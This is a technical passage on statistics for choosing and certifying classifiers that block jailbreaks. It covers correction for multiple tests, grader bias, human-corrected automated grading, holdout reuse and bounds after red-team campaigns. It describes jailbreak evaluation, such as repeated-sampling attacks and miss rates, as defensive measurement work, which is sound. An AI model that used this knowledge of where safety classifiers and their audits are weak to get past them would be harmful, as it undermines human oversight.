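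### When strict correction certifies nobody

Zecchin and colleagues acknowledge that family-wise control is often so strict that no candidate passes. This is a serious problem for human red teaming, where budgets are small. If the developer in the running example gives all 16 candidates 200 gradings each, Bonferroni and Holm both allow at most 8 misses for the first certificate. The best candidate meets this requirement about one time in three, and each rival with an 8% miss rate meets it about one time in fifty. In roughly two cases out of three, the developer uses 3,200 gradings and certifies no candidate, although four meet the limit.

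Controlling the false discovery rate at 20% would help somewhat, because 10 misses would then be few enough for the first approval, and the best candidate has a 58% chance of meeting that threshold. But a shortlist with a one-in-five error rate is not reliable enough for deployment.

An early round only decides where the next gradings go, so the developer can drop the candidates with the most misses without certifying any of them. Under Sequential Halving, each of the two finalists gets 750 of the same 3,200 gradings. The developer can then apply the strict Bonferroni threshold of 0.0031, which allows up to 52 misses in 750 prompts. If the best candidate reaches the final, it has about a 99% chance of passing.

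The developer must still divide the 5% by 16, not by two, because the finalists were chosen partly on results that count again in the final test. Dividing by 16 is enough if the prompts are in random order and the developer tests for approval only at 750. The elimination rounds only determine which candidates the developer tests on all 750 prompts. A bad candidate can get a false certificate only if it would miss 52 or fewer of those prompts, and the chance of that is below 0.0031 whether or not the developer finishes testing it.

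## Grading errors that differ between candidates

All the tests so far assume that each grade is correct. If the grader makes mistakes equally often with every candidate, the developer only loses some precision. If it makes more mistakes with one candidate than with another, the results can favour the worse one, and correcting for multiple tests won't help. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it.

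The first condition also applies in medicine, where the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment can't be fairly compared with the share alive three years after an old one, however many patients took part. An attack success rate similarly depends on which requests the attackers make, what counts as a harmful answer and what the attackers may do, including how many times they may try, so two rates are comparable only when these are the same.

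### The same number of tries for every candidate

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers drew 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. For the second, they drew a single answer. If a prompt has a chance $p$ of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

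$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this is 0.98, so a prompt that succeeds on 1% of tries is almost always counted as a success under the first counting rule.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how much the counting rule matters. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under many sampling settings. At most settings, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose considerably at settings that made the answers more varied. At those settings, more requests had a small chance of success on each try instead of almost none, and many of these requests succeeded at least once over repeated tries.

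The number of tries can also change which of two classifiers ranks higher. Suppose every attack prompt has a 5% chance of getting past candidate A on each try, while 8% of prompts always get past candidate B and the rest never do. With one try per prompt, A has a miss rate of 5% and B has a miss rate of 8%. With ten tries, A's rises to 40% and B's stays at 8%. So before testing begins, the developer has to decide which rate matters. Using each grading on a new prompt gives the most precise comparison, but it measures the one-try rate. If real attackers can retry freely, the developer should give every candidate the same number of tries per prompt, more than one, and count a miss if any try succeeds.

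### Prompts that aren't clearly harmful

The second condition can fail before anyone grades an answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak test with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. The test's creators had written the prompts as violations of AI companies' usage policies, but answering only one would clearly have broken the OpenAI policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many only asked whether the system could do something the policy forbids.

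Harmless prompts mislabelled as attacks put a precise classifier at a disadvantage. If 20 of 400 "attack" prompts are really harmless, a candidate that rightly lets all 20 through may appear to have 20 extra misses, which adds 5 percentage points to its miss rate. The developer should have experts check the prompts before the first round, because if prompts are removed after the results are seen, people may suspect that the choice of which to remove favoured one candidate.

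### How a fallible grader changes the observed rate

A grader can wrongly mark a harmless answer as harmful, or miss a harmful one. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the grader marks as harmful (the true positive rate), and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful (the false positive rate). On average, the observed rate is

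$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha).$$

If the grader's two error rates are the same for both candidates, the observed gap between the candidates is the true gap multiplied by $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. The developer needs more gradings to detect this smaller gap, but the candidates stay in the right order as long as the grader flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

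Two systems with the same true rate can have different observed rates even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but their average observed rates are 46% and 60%. The table gives the error rates that these figures imply.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
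| Harmful answers marked harmful | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers marked harmful | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average observed rate | 46% | 60% |

For System 2, the calculation is $0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. The grader makes the same number of mistakes on both systems, but its mistakes are mostly false alarms on System 2 and more often missed harm on System 1.

False alarms do more damage when misses are rare, because nearly all answers are harmless. Take the best candidate in the running example, A, with a miss rate of 5%, and a rival B at 8%. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers from either, but wrongly marks 6% of A's harmless answers and only 1% of B's. The observed rates are

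$$\text{A: } 0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.06 \times 0.95 \approx 10.2\%,$$
$$\text{B: } 0.90 \times 0.08 + 0.01 \times 0.92 \approx 8.1\%.$$

B now looks better. A false positive rate of just 4% for A would already be enough to reverse the order.

More prompts make this worse, because the observed gap settles at about 2 points in B's favour while its random error keeps shrinking. With 3,000 separate prompts for each candidate, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of finding A significantly worse. A race would then drop A, the better candidate, with a p-value that looks convincing.

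### Evidence that errors differ

Chouldechova and colleagues give several examples of grading errors that differ between models. In one study they cite, two automated graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another table from the same study, changing the grader reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model grader gave 64% and 36%.

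A larger human audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compared four automated graders with human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On plain harmful requests, one grader was 45% accurate for one model and 58% for another. People labelled only answers that a fifth automated grader had already marked as harmful, so most of the easy refusals were missing and these figures understate accuracy on a full set of results. They are still evidence that a grader's errors depend on which model it is grading. Averaging several graders' scores didn't solve the problem, because the graders often made the same mistakes.

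The audit also found that much of the apparent success of an attack based on many repeated tries came from false alarms, which become more likely as the number of tries grows. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless answers.

Classifiers could easily cause unequal grading errors too. One candidate may replace a blocked answer with a short refusal, while another stops the answer after two paragraphs about a dangerous chemical. A grader that reacts to the topic will probably mark the second candidate's harmless fragments as harmful more often than the first candidate's refusals.

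### Correcting automated grades with human ones

The developer can run the automated grader on every result and have people grade a random sample of them. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human grades to remove the automated grader's bias.

For two candidates on $N$ shared prompts, let $a_i$ be the paired score (+1, −1 or 0, as before) that the automated grader gives prompt $i$, and $h_i$ the one that people would give. People grade both candidates' results on a random set $S$ of $n$ prompts. The estimated difference in miss rates is

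$$\hat D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} (a_j - h_j).$$

The first term is the automated difference over all the prompts, and the second is the automated grader's average error on the prompts that people graded. Because $S$ is random, the expected value of the second term is the average of $a_i - h_i$ over all $N$ prompts. Subtracting it cancels every $a_i$ and leaves the average of $h_i$, so on average the estimate equals what people would have found by grading every prompt, however biased the automated grader is.

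Suppose A and B face 4,000 shared prompts, with the grading errors described above, and people grade both results on 400 of them.

| | Automated, all 4,000 | Automated, the 400 | People, the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's misses | 408 | 41 | 20 |
| B's misses | 325 | 32 | 32 |
| B minus A, in percentage points | −2.08 | −2.25 | +3.00 |

On the 400 prompts, the automated difference is 5.25 points too low. The corrected estimate is $-2.08 + 5.25 \approx 3.2$ points, so B is worse after all.

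The developer has to measure this correction separately for each candidate. If people check the automated grader only on the deployed classifier, and the developer applies the same correction to all 16 candidates, the differences in bias remain. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each system.

### When the automated grader saves nothing

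Removing the bias doesn't necessarily save any human work. Let $\sigma_h^2$ be the variance of the human score per prompt and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the automated grader's error $a_i - h_i$. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{N} + \sigma_e^2\left(\frac1n - \frac1N\right).$$

Human grades alone would give a variance of $\sigma_h^2/n$, so the automated grader helps only if $\sigma_e^2$ is smaller than $\sigma_h^2$. In the example, $\sigma_h^2$ is 0.049, as in the earlier paired comparison, while $\sigma_e^2$ is about 0.075 if the grader's mistakes on A and B are unrelated. In that case, the corrected estimate is less precise than the 3-point difference from the 400 human-graded prompts, and the developer could have skipped the automated grader.

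A reliance factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1 can limit the damage. It multiplies every automated score in both terms, so the estimate stays unbiased for any $\rho$. At $\rho = 0$ the estimate uses only the human grades, and at $\rho = 1$ it is the same as the one above. The next table compares the options, and its last row adds a better grader, which flags 95% of harmful answers and 0.5% of harmless ones for both candidates.

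| Grading | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| People only, 400 prompts | 1.1 points |
| With the poor grader, full reliance | 1.3 points |
| With the poor grader, reliance factor 0.4 | 0.9 points |
| With the better grader, full reliance | 0.7 points |

With the better grader, 400 human-graded prompts are as informative as about 1,000 without it. People would need to grade around 150 prompts instead of 430 for an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gap. But those 150 prompts would contain only two or three grading errors on average, too few for a reliable estimate of $\sigma_e^2$. A developer who happened to see no errors would calculate a standard error that is much too small.

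Low miss rates also make accuracy figures misleading. For the miss rate of a single candidate, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the error variance as the share of wrong automated grades minus the square of the bias. At a true miss rate of 5%, a program that calls every answer harmless is 95% accurate, but its error variance is $0.05 - 0.05^2 = 0.0475$, the same as the variance of the human grades, so it saves no human grades. Graders that are only 80% accurate, like those in the example with two systems, would reduce the number of human grades needed by a fifth or a quarter at a true miss rate of 50%.

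Even with the best reliance factor, an automated grader saves no human grading if its grades are uncorrelated with people's, and little if people can already grade nearly every result.

### Letting the data set the reliance

The developer doesn't know in advance how good the automated grader is. The adaptive method R-AutoEval+, described in the monograph by Farzaneh and Simeone, runs several reliance factors at once, each with its own e-value for certifying a candidate. After each human label, it gives more weight to the factors with larger e-values. The weights depend only on earlier results, so the combined e-value keeps its guarantee. Under certain conditions on how the bets are set, and as the permitted chance of error approaches zero, R-AutoEval+ needs no more human labels than the better of two simpler methods, one that ignores the automated grader and one that relies on it fully.

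Farzaneh and Simeone tested these methods on 20 settings of a program that schedules wireless traffic, 16 of which met the required limit. With 80 true labels, the method that relied fully on automated grades certified 94% of those 16 on average, compared with 59% for the method that used only true labels. Even with 2,000 labels, the method that used only true labels still missed more than 20% of them. The adaptive method did almost as well as full reliance after a warm-up of fewer than 50 labels.

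These savings are probably much larger than a developer would get in red teaming. The simulated automated grader copied 90% of each true result's deviation from its average and added a small fixed bias. When the method relies fully on this grader, only about 1% of the variance of the true results remains. An automated grader reading partial answers about weapons will rarely match an expert's grades that closely. The more useful result for red teaming is that the adaptive method can fall back on human labels when the automated grader turns out to be poor.

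### Choosing which results people grade

Instead of a uniform random sample, the developer might have people grade every answer that the automated grader marked as harmful and a random 5% of the others. Each result that had a 5% chance of selection then has to count 20 times, which is called inverse-probability weighting. If people confirm 180 harmful answers among the marked ones and find 2 in the 5% sample, the estimate is $180 + 2 \times 20 = 220$ misses, or 5.5% of 4,000. One more harmful answer in the 5% sample would raise the estimate by 0.5 percentage points, so a 5% sample may be too small.

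Weighting becomes more complicated when earlier results affect what people grade next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, study this problem for rankings based on which of two models' answers people prefer. They use inverse-probability weights. They also use a separate reliance factor for each pair of models, because an automated grader may predict people's preferences well for one pair and badly for another. In simulations, their method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

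They also prove that human sampling must continue however good the automated grader is, because people's preferences are partly random. If the chance of selecting a pair for human grading shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of how often one model beats the other can keep improving at the usual rate. A developer testing classifiers should therefore have people grade some results from every remaining candidate in every round. An automated grader that was accurate on the easy prompts of the first round may also fail on harder ones later.

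### When people disagree

Prediction-powered inference corrects the automated grades towards the human graders' standard, and people often disagree about partly harmful answers. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people independently labelled 240 answers as safe, ambiguous or harmful, then settled their disagreements. Only 132 answers ended up labelled safe or harmful. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automated graders disagreed, so the share of unclear answers in ordinary results is probably lower. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 on a random sample of 270 answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

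Clear rules and training help reduce grading errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders used a five-level scale from refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance or anything above it as harmful. The outside graders first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. But graders had to judge whether the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. A developer who wants to prevent real weapons work may need graders to judge whether the instructions would work. The rubrics in Anthropic's campaigns are closer to this, because they count useful details.

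How partial answers are graded can decide which candidate wins. Suppose that on 400 prompts, candidate A lets through 20 clearly harmful answers and 15 partial ones, while candidate B lets through 28 and 4. A has fewer misses if partial answers count as harmless (20 against 28), but B has fewer if they count as harmful (32 against 35). The developer should calculate the results both ways and avoid dropping a candidate when the ranking depends on how partial answers are counted.

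If graders disagree equally often about every candidate, the comparison becomes noisier but stays roughly fair. To check whether the rates are similar, a second person can grade a random sample of each candidate's results. When the two graders disagree, a third can decide without knowing which candidate produced the result.

### Hiding the candidate from the graders

A grader who knows that an answer came from the new classifier may grade it more leniently. Prediction-powered inference would not correct this bias, because it treats human grades as correct. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that take spoken input, the people who graded 500 answers could not see the model's name, whether the defence was present, or the automated label. Graders who see the automated label may follow it, which would make the automated grader look more accurate than it is.

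The automated grader in that study wrongly marked 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* concludes that the true safety improvement is, if anything, larger than reported. That would follow if the error rates were the same with and without the defence, because equal error rates make the measured difference smaller than the true one. But if the defence changed how many refusals mentioned the dangerous topic, the rate of false alarms could differ between the two conditions. A single table of errors for all 500 answers can't show whether this happened.

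Hiding a classifier's name may not keep graders from identifying it, because each candidate can have its own refusal message. The developer can replace all complete refusals with the same neutral text before grading. Answers that stop halfway will still reveal an output classifier, so the developer needs to define in the written rules how much harmful detail an unfinished answer must contain to count as a miss. Mixing all the candidates' results in random order within each batch spreads any drift in the graders' standards evenly over the candidates.

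## Testing the surviving classifier afresh

Elimination leaves the developer with one classifier, whose measured miss rate is probably lower than its true miss rate. The developer chose this classifier because it had few misses, and luck may partly explain why it had so few.

Suppose all 16 candidates had a true miss rate of 8%, and each faced 200 separate prompts. The standard error of each score is 1.92 percentage points. The lowest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected best score is

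$$8\% - 1.77 \times 1.92\% \approx 4.6\%.$$

The exact binomial calculation gives 4.8% instead, because counts of rare misses are skewed. By either estimate, the winner looks as good as the best candidate in the running example, but attackers would get past it 8% of the time.

Shared prompts reduce this inflation because the candidates' scores rise and fall together. If any two candidates' results have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 3.4 points to 2.4, and the expected best score is about 5.6%. Sixteen copies of one classifier would have no inflation. But if the shared prompts happen to be easy, every candidate's score is too low. This error cancels when the developer ranks the candidates, though it remains in the winner's measured miss rate.

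### How much choosing on the test set inflates a score

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured this inflation directly. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that people fix before training a model. Textbooks forbid choosing them by their test-set performance, but many published programs do so.

In each run, the researchers split a dataset at random into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings. They picked one model by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy, then compared the two models' accuracy on the test set. The validation and test sets are the same size, so the two picks should be equally good on average, and the mean gap in test accuracy estimates how much choosing a model by its test accuracy inflates that accuracy. They did 30 runs for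 each pairing of eight model designs with five datasets, training 36,000 models in total.

| Dataset and task | Test items per run | Mean inflation, in points | Range over the eight designs | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, recognising photographs | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA, judging grammar | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 20% |
| MRPC, spotting paraphrases | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 13% |
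| MNIST-1D, classifying simple signals | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 41% |
| RTE, judging whether one text follows from another | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 26% |

The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and dataset, but in 35 of them it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. It hardly affected the rankings. On three datasets the eight designs kept the same order whichever set the researchers tuned on, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal neighbours below first place swapped positions.

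These results are more reassuring for choosing a classifier than for reporting its miss rate. The winner's score is inflated by about half to one standard error of a single test score, whereas the best of 30 equally good models with independent errors would be inflated by about two. The inflation is smaller here because some settings are better than others and models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If the same proportions held for classifiers tested on 200 prompts each, with a miss rate near 8%, the winner's measured miss rate would be 1 to 2 points too low. That error is small relative to an accuracy of 68% but large relative to a miss rate of 5%.

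Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer images that other researchers had collected to match the original. The models tuned on the test set lost their advantage, scoring 86.12% against 86.16% for the models chosen on validation data. Both figures were almost 8 points below the accuracy on the original images, a drop that earlier researchers attributed mostly to differences between the two image sets. A higher miss rate on new attack prompts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier's old score was inflated, since the new prompts may be harder.

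Cunningham and colleagues tuned their combination weights on the same recorded exchanges they used for testing. This is a mild case of tuning on the test set, since equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. They tuned only one number for each pair, and at a miss rate near 1% the standard error on 7,000 independent exchanges is about 0.12 percentage points, so tuning probably inflated the measured performance by less than that.

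### When earlier results shape later candidates

Fregonara and colleagues chose all their settings at random, and they warn that search methods that learn from earlier results could overfit more. A developer who retrains a classifier after each test and retests it on the same prompts is using such a method.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing a holdout set (data kept back for checking a model) can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, because the analyst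 had already used that set to choose the attributes.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, restricts what the analyst learns from the holdout set. For each question, such as how accurate a new classifier is, it compares the answer on the training set with the answer on the holdout set. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of holdout items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but much faster with the number of times the analyst may overfit.

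The proven guarantees are impractical for human grading. For 16 questions, a budget of one, a tolerance of 3 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 12 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues used much looser values in their experiment. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives explicit confidence bounds for Thresholdout, but with a threshold of 1 point and a 5% chance of error, the margin is at least 4.5 points no matter how large the holdout set is.

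*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where teams submit many classifiers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. If the margin is 1 percentage point and the team's best miss rate is 6%, a new version that scores 5.6% still appears as 6%, while one that scores 4.8% appears as 5%. The team therefore doesn't see small lucky improvements and can't use them to guide later versions.

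To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt submitted random guesses for 4,000 yes-or-no labels, kept those that scored better than half, and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard the combination appeared much better than chance, though it was no better than chance on new data. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, this attack can inflate the score in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error is at most proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely grows with the number of submissions.

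No leaderboard can eliminate the problem. Blum and Hardt prove that the worst-case error in the best score is at least proportional to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even for classifiers fixed in advance. *The Ladder* tracks a separate best score for each team, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five groups in one company that each tune against the same attack prompts would need about five times as many prompts as one group would for the same guarantee.

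A developer can apply the same principle without implementing the full method by showing the team a result on protected prompts only when a new version clearly beats the old one. A variant of the Ladder that needs no preset margin requires an improvement of one standard error of the paired difference. With 800 shared prompts and the overlap assumed earlier, that is about 0.8 points.

### Reserving prompts for the final test

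The simplest protection against selection bias is to reserve a set of prompts that nobody uses until one candidate is left. The survivor's score on these prompts is free of that bias, and the developer can test it against the limit at the full 5% level. The reserved set should contain all the prompts from certain attackers, because if each attacker's prompts are split between the reserved set and the set used for selection, the same tricks appear in both.

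In the running example, the developer could spend 2,400 gradings on Sequential Halving and keep 800 for the survivor.

| | All 3,200 in elimination | 2,400 in elimination, 800 reserved |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts per candidate in each round | 50, 100, 200, 400 | 37, 75, 150, 300 |
| Elimination gradings of each finalist | 750 | 562 |
| Chance of choosing the wrong candidate, separate prompts | roughly 5% | roughly 9% |
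| Most misses allowed under the 10% limit | 52 in 750 | 65 in 800 |
| Chance that a candidate at 5% passes | about 99% | over 99% |
| Chance that a candidate at 8% passes | about 16% | about 58% |

The reserve nearly doubles the chance of choosing the wrong candidate, and the wrong choice is usually one of the rivals at 8%. On shared prompts, the chance probably stays near 1%. The reserve also raises the total number of prompts from 750 to 1,362, because it tests only one candidate and each of the 800 gradings therefore needs a new prompt.

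In return, the final test is easier to pass, because the developer no longer divides the 5% among 16 candidates. The developer also gets an unbiased estimate of the best candidate's miss rate. If it misses 40 of the 800 prompts, the 95% interval is about 3.6% to 6.8%.

In this example, a developer who only wants to certify one of 16 fixed candidates doesn't need a reserve, since the best one passes the stricter test about 99% of the time. A reserve is worth keeping if the team changed candidates during the elimination, because there are then no longer 16 known candidates to correct for. It is also worth keeping if someone will rely on the miss rate itself, for instance to estimate how many attacks would succeed each month.

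### Correcting the results already collected

Corrected inference needs no new gradings. *Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for active data collection (ADC), in which a program tests promising options more often. Ordinary p-values are wrong for such data because the same lucky results determine what the program tests next, which options the analyst compares and how large the difference looks.

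Their method holds everything constant except the difference of interest and finds all the values of that difference that would have led the program to test the same options in the same order and the analyst to make the same comparison. It then calculates the p-value from a bell curve restricted to those values.

For example, suppose two finalists have been graded equally often, and A leads B by 1.9 standard errors. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.029. But the developer tests whether A is better only because A came first, so the difference could not have been negative. The corrected calculation therefore uses only the positive half of the bell curve, which doubles the p-value to 0.057. After several rounds of elimination, the calculation would also exclude any value that would have changed which classifier was eliminated in a round.

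Nishino and colleagues tested the method with two common search programs. In simulations with no real differences, its false positive rate was close to the intended 5%, while ordinary tests had higher rates. On four real datasets, it detected a difference between the best and worst regions in 40% to nearly 100% of repetitions. A Bonferroni correction for every path the search could have taken detected one in at most 6%.

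The exact guarantee doesn't yet cover human grading of rare misses. It assumes independent, bell-shaped noise with a known variance, but yes-or-no results have a variance that depends on the unknown miss rate, and candidates tested on the same prompts have correlated results. Nishino and colleagues leave other kinds of noise to future work. The method also requires every choice to follow a written rule that a computer can replay, so it can't correct for a manager's decision to keep a candidate because its failures seemed easy to fix.

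### Letting attackers adapt to the survivor

To get evidence about attackers who adapt, the developer needs to run a new campaign against the surviving classifier, as Cunningham and colleagues did for their production system after the replay. Reserved prompts come from the same population as the others, and correcting a p-value adds no prompts, so neither method gives attackers a chance to study the chosen classifier.

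A campaign like this can reveal a weakness that no earlier prompt exposed, but it measures the miss rate poorly because attackers abandon approaches that fail and repeat those that work. A campaign that finds no weakness is also weak evidence that none exists, as the later expert attacks on the two-stage system showed.

A red-team campaign tests the whole surviving classifier afresh, so luck in the elimination rounds doesn't bias its result. But if the developer runs several campaigns and reports the one with the fewest successful attacks, that selection again makes the classifier look safer than it is.

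### What a clean result is worth

If a candidate has a true miss rate of $p$, its chance of stopping all of $n$ independent attack prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no misses, 300 prompts support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. A few misses raise the limit quickly.

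| Misses | 95% upper limit | With 300 prompts | With 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6% | 0.26% |

A developer who needs a limit of 1% should plan for more than 300 prompts. Even a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of stopping all 300.

The limit holds only for prompts drawn from the same population as those in the test, so a clean result gives no limit for a technique that nobody tried. If 20 attackers each wrote 15 prompts using a single trick, so that each attacker's prompts succeed or fail together, the test gives only 20 independent results and the upper limit is about 14%. The limit also rises, to about 3.3/n, if graders recognise only 90% of harmful answers.

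The limit is also weaker if the developer uses the same prompts to choose the classifier. If the developer tests all 16 candidates on $n = 300$ prompts and picks one that had no misses, a Bonferroni correction raises the limit from 1% to $\ln(16/0.05)/n \approx 5.8/n$, or 1.9%.

The same arithmetic helps interpret the result for Anthropic's production system, which had no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries. Even if the queries were independent, the upper limit would be about 15 per million, more than twice the 5.8 per million observed for the last-generation system.

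### If the survivor fails

A failed test doesn't prove that the classifier is above the limit. In the running example, a candidate at 8% fails the final test about 42% of the time even though it meets the 10% limit. If the developer keeps adding prompts until the classifier passes, each new check gives a bad candidate another chance to pass, unless the developer planned for this with an e-value.

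Testing the runner-up next has the same problem. If both candidates are above the limit and each gets a test at the 5% level, the chance of approving one of them can approach 10%. Using new prompts for the runner-up doesn't avoid this, because the extra risk comes from having a second chance to pass. Fixed-sequence testing can use the full 5% each time only because it stops at the first failure, but this developer continues testing after a failure.

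The developer can allow for a second test by splitting the 5% chance of error between two candidates before opening the reserve. At 2.5% each, a candidate can miss at most 63 of 800 prompts, down from 65. This stricter limit applies to the first candidate even if the second is never tested. A candidate with a 5% miss rate still passes almost every time, but the chance of passing with an 8% miss rate falls from 58% to about 48%.

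Whether the team can use the reserve again depends on what it learns from the failure. SparseValidate, the second method that Dwork and colleagues propose, returns only yes or no, and its error bound comes from counting the possible histories of answers. If a team has asked 19 questions and at most two of the answers were failures, there are $1 + 19 + 171 = 191$ possible histories, so the chance of a wrong answer to the next question can be up to 191 times its usual value. If the team stops at the first pass, each new test can follow only one history, in which every earlier answer was a failure. The team then only needs to divide the 5% by the planned number of tests, even if it redesigns the classifier between tests.

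This works only if the team learns nothing except that the classifier failed. Once the team reads the prompts that got through and retrains the classifier on them, those prompts are no longer a fair test of the new version. Reading them may still be the best use of the reserve, since they show what to fix, but the repaired classifier will need new prompts. A developer who expects to make repairs could divide the 800 prompts into two sets of 400, written by different attackers, and open the second only after finishing the repairs.
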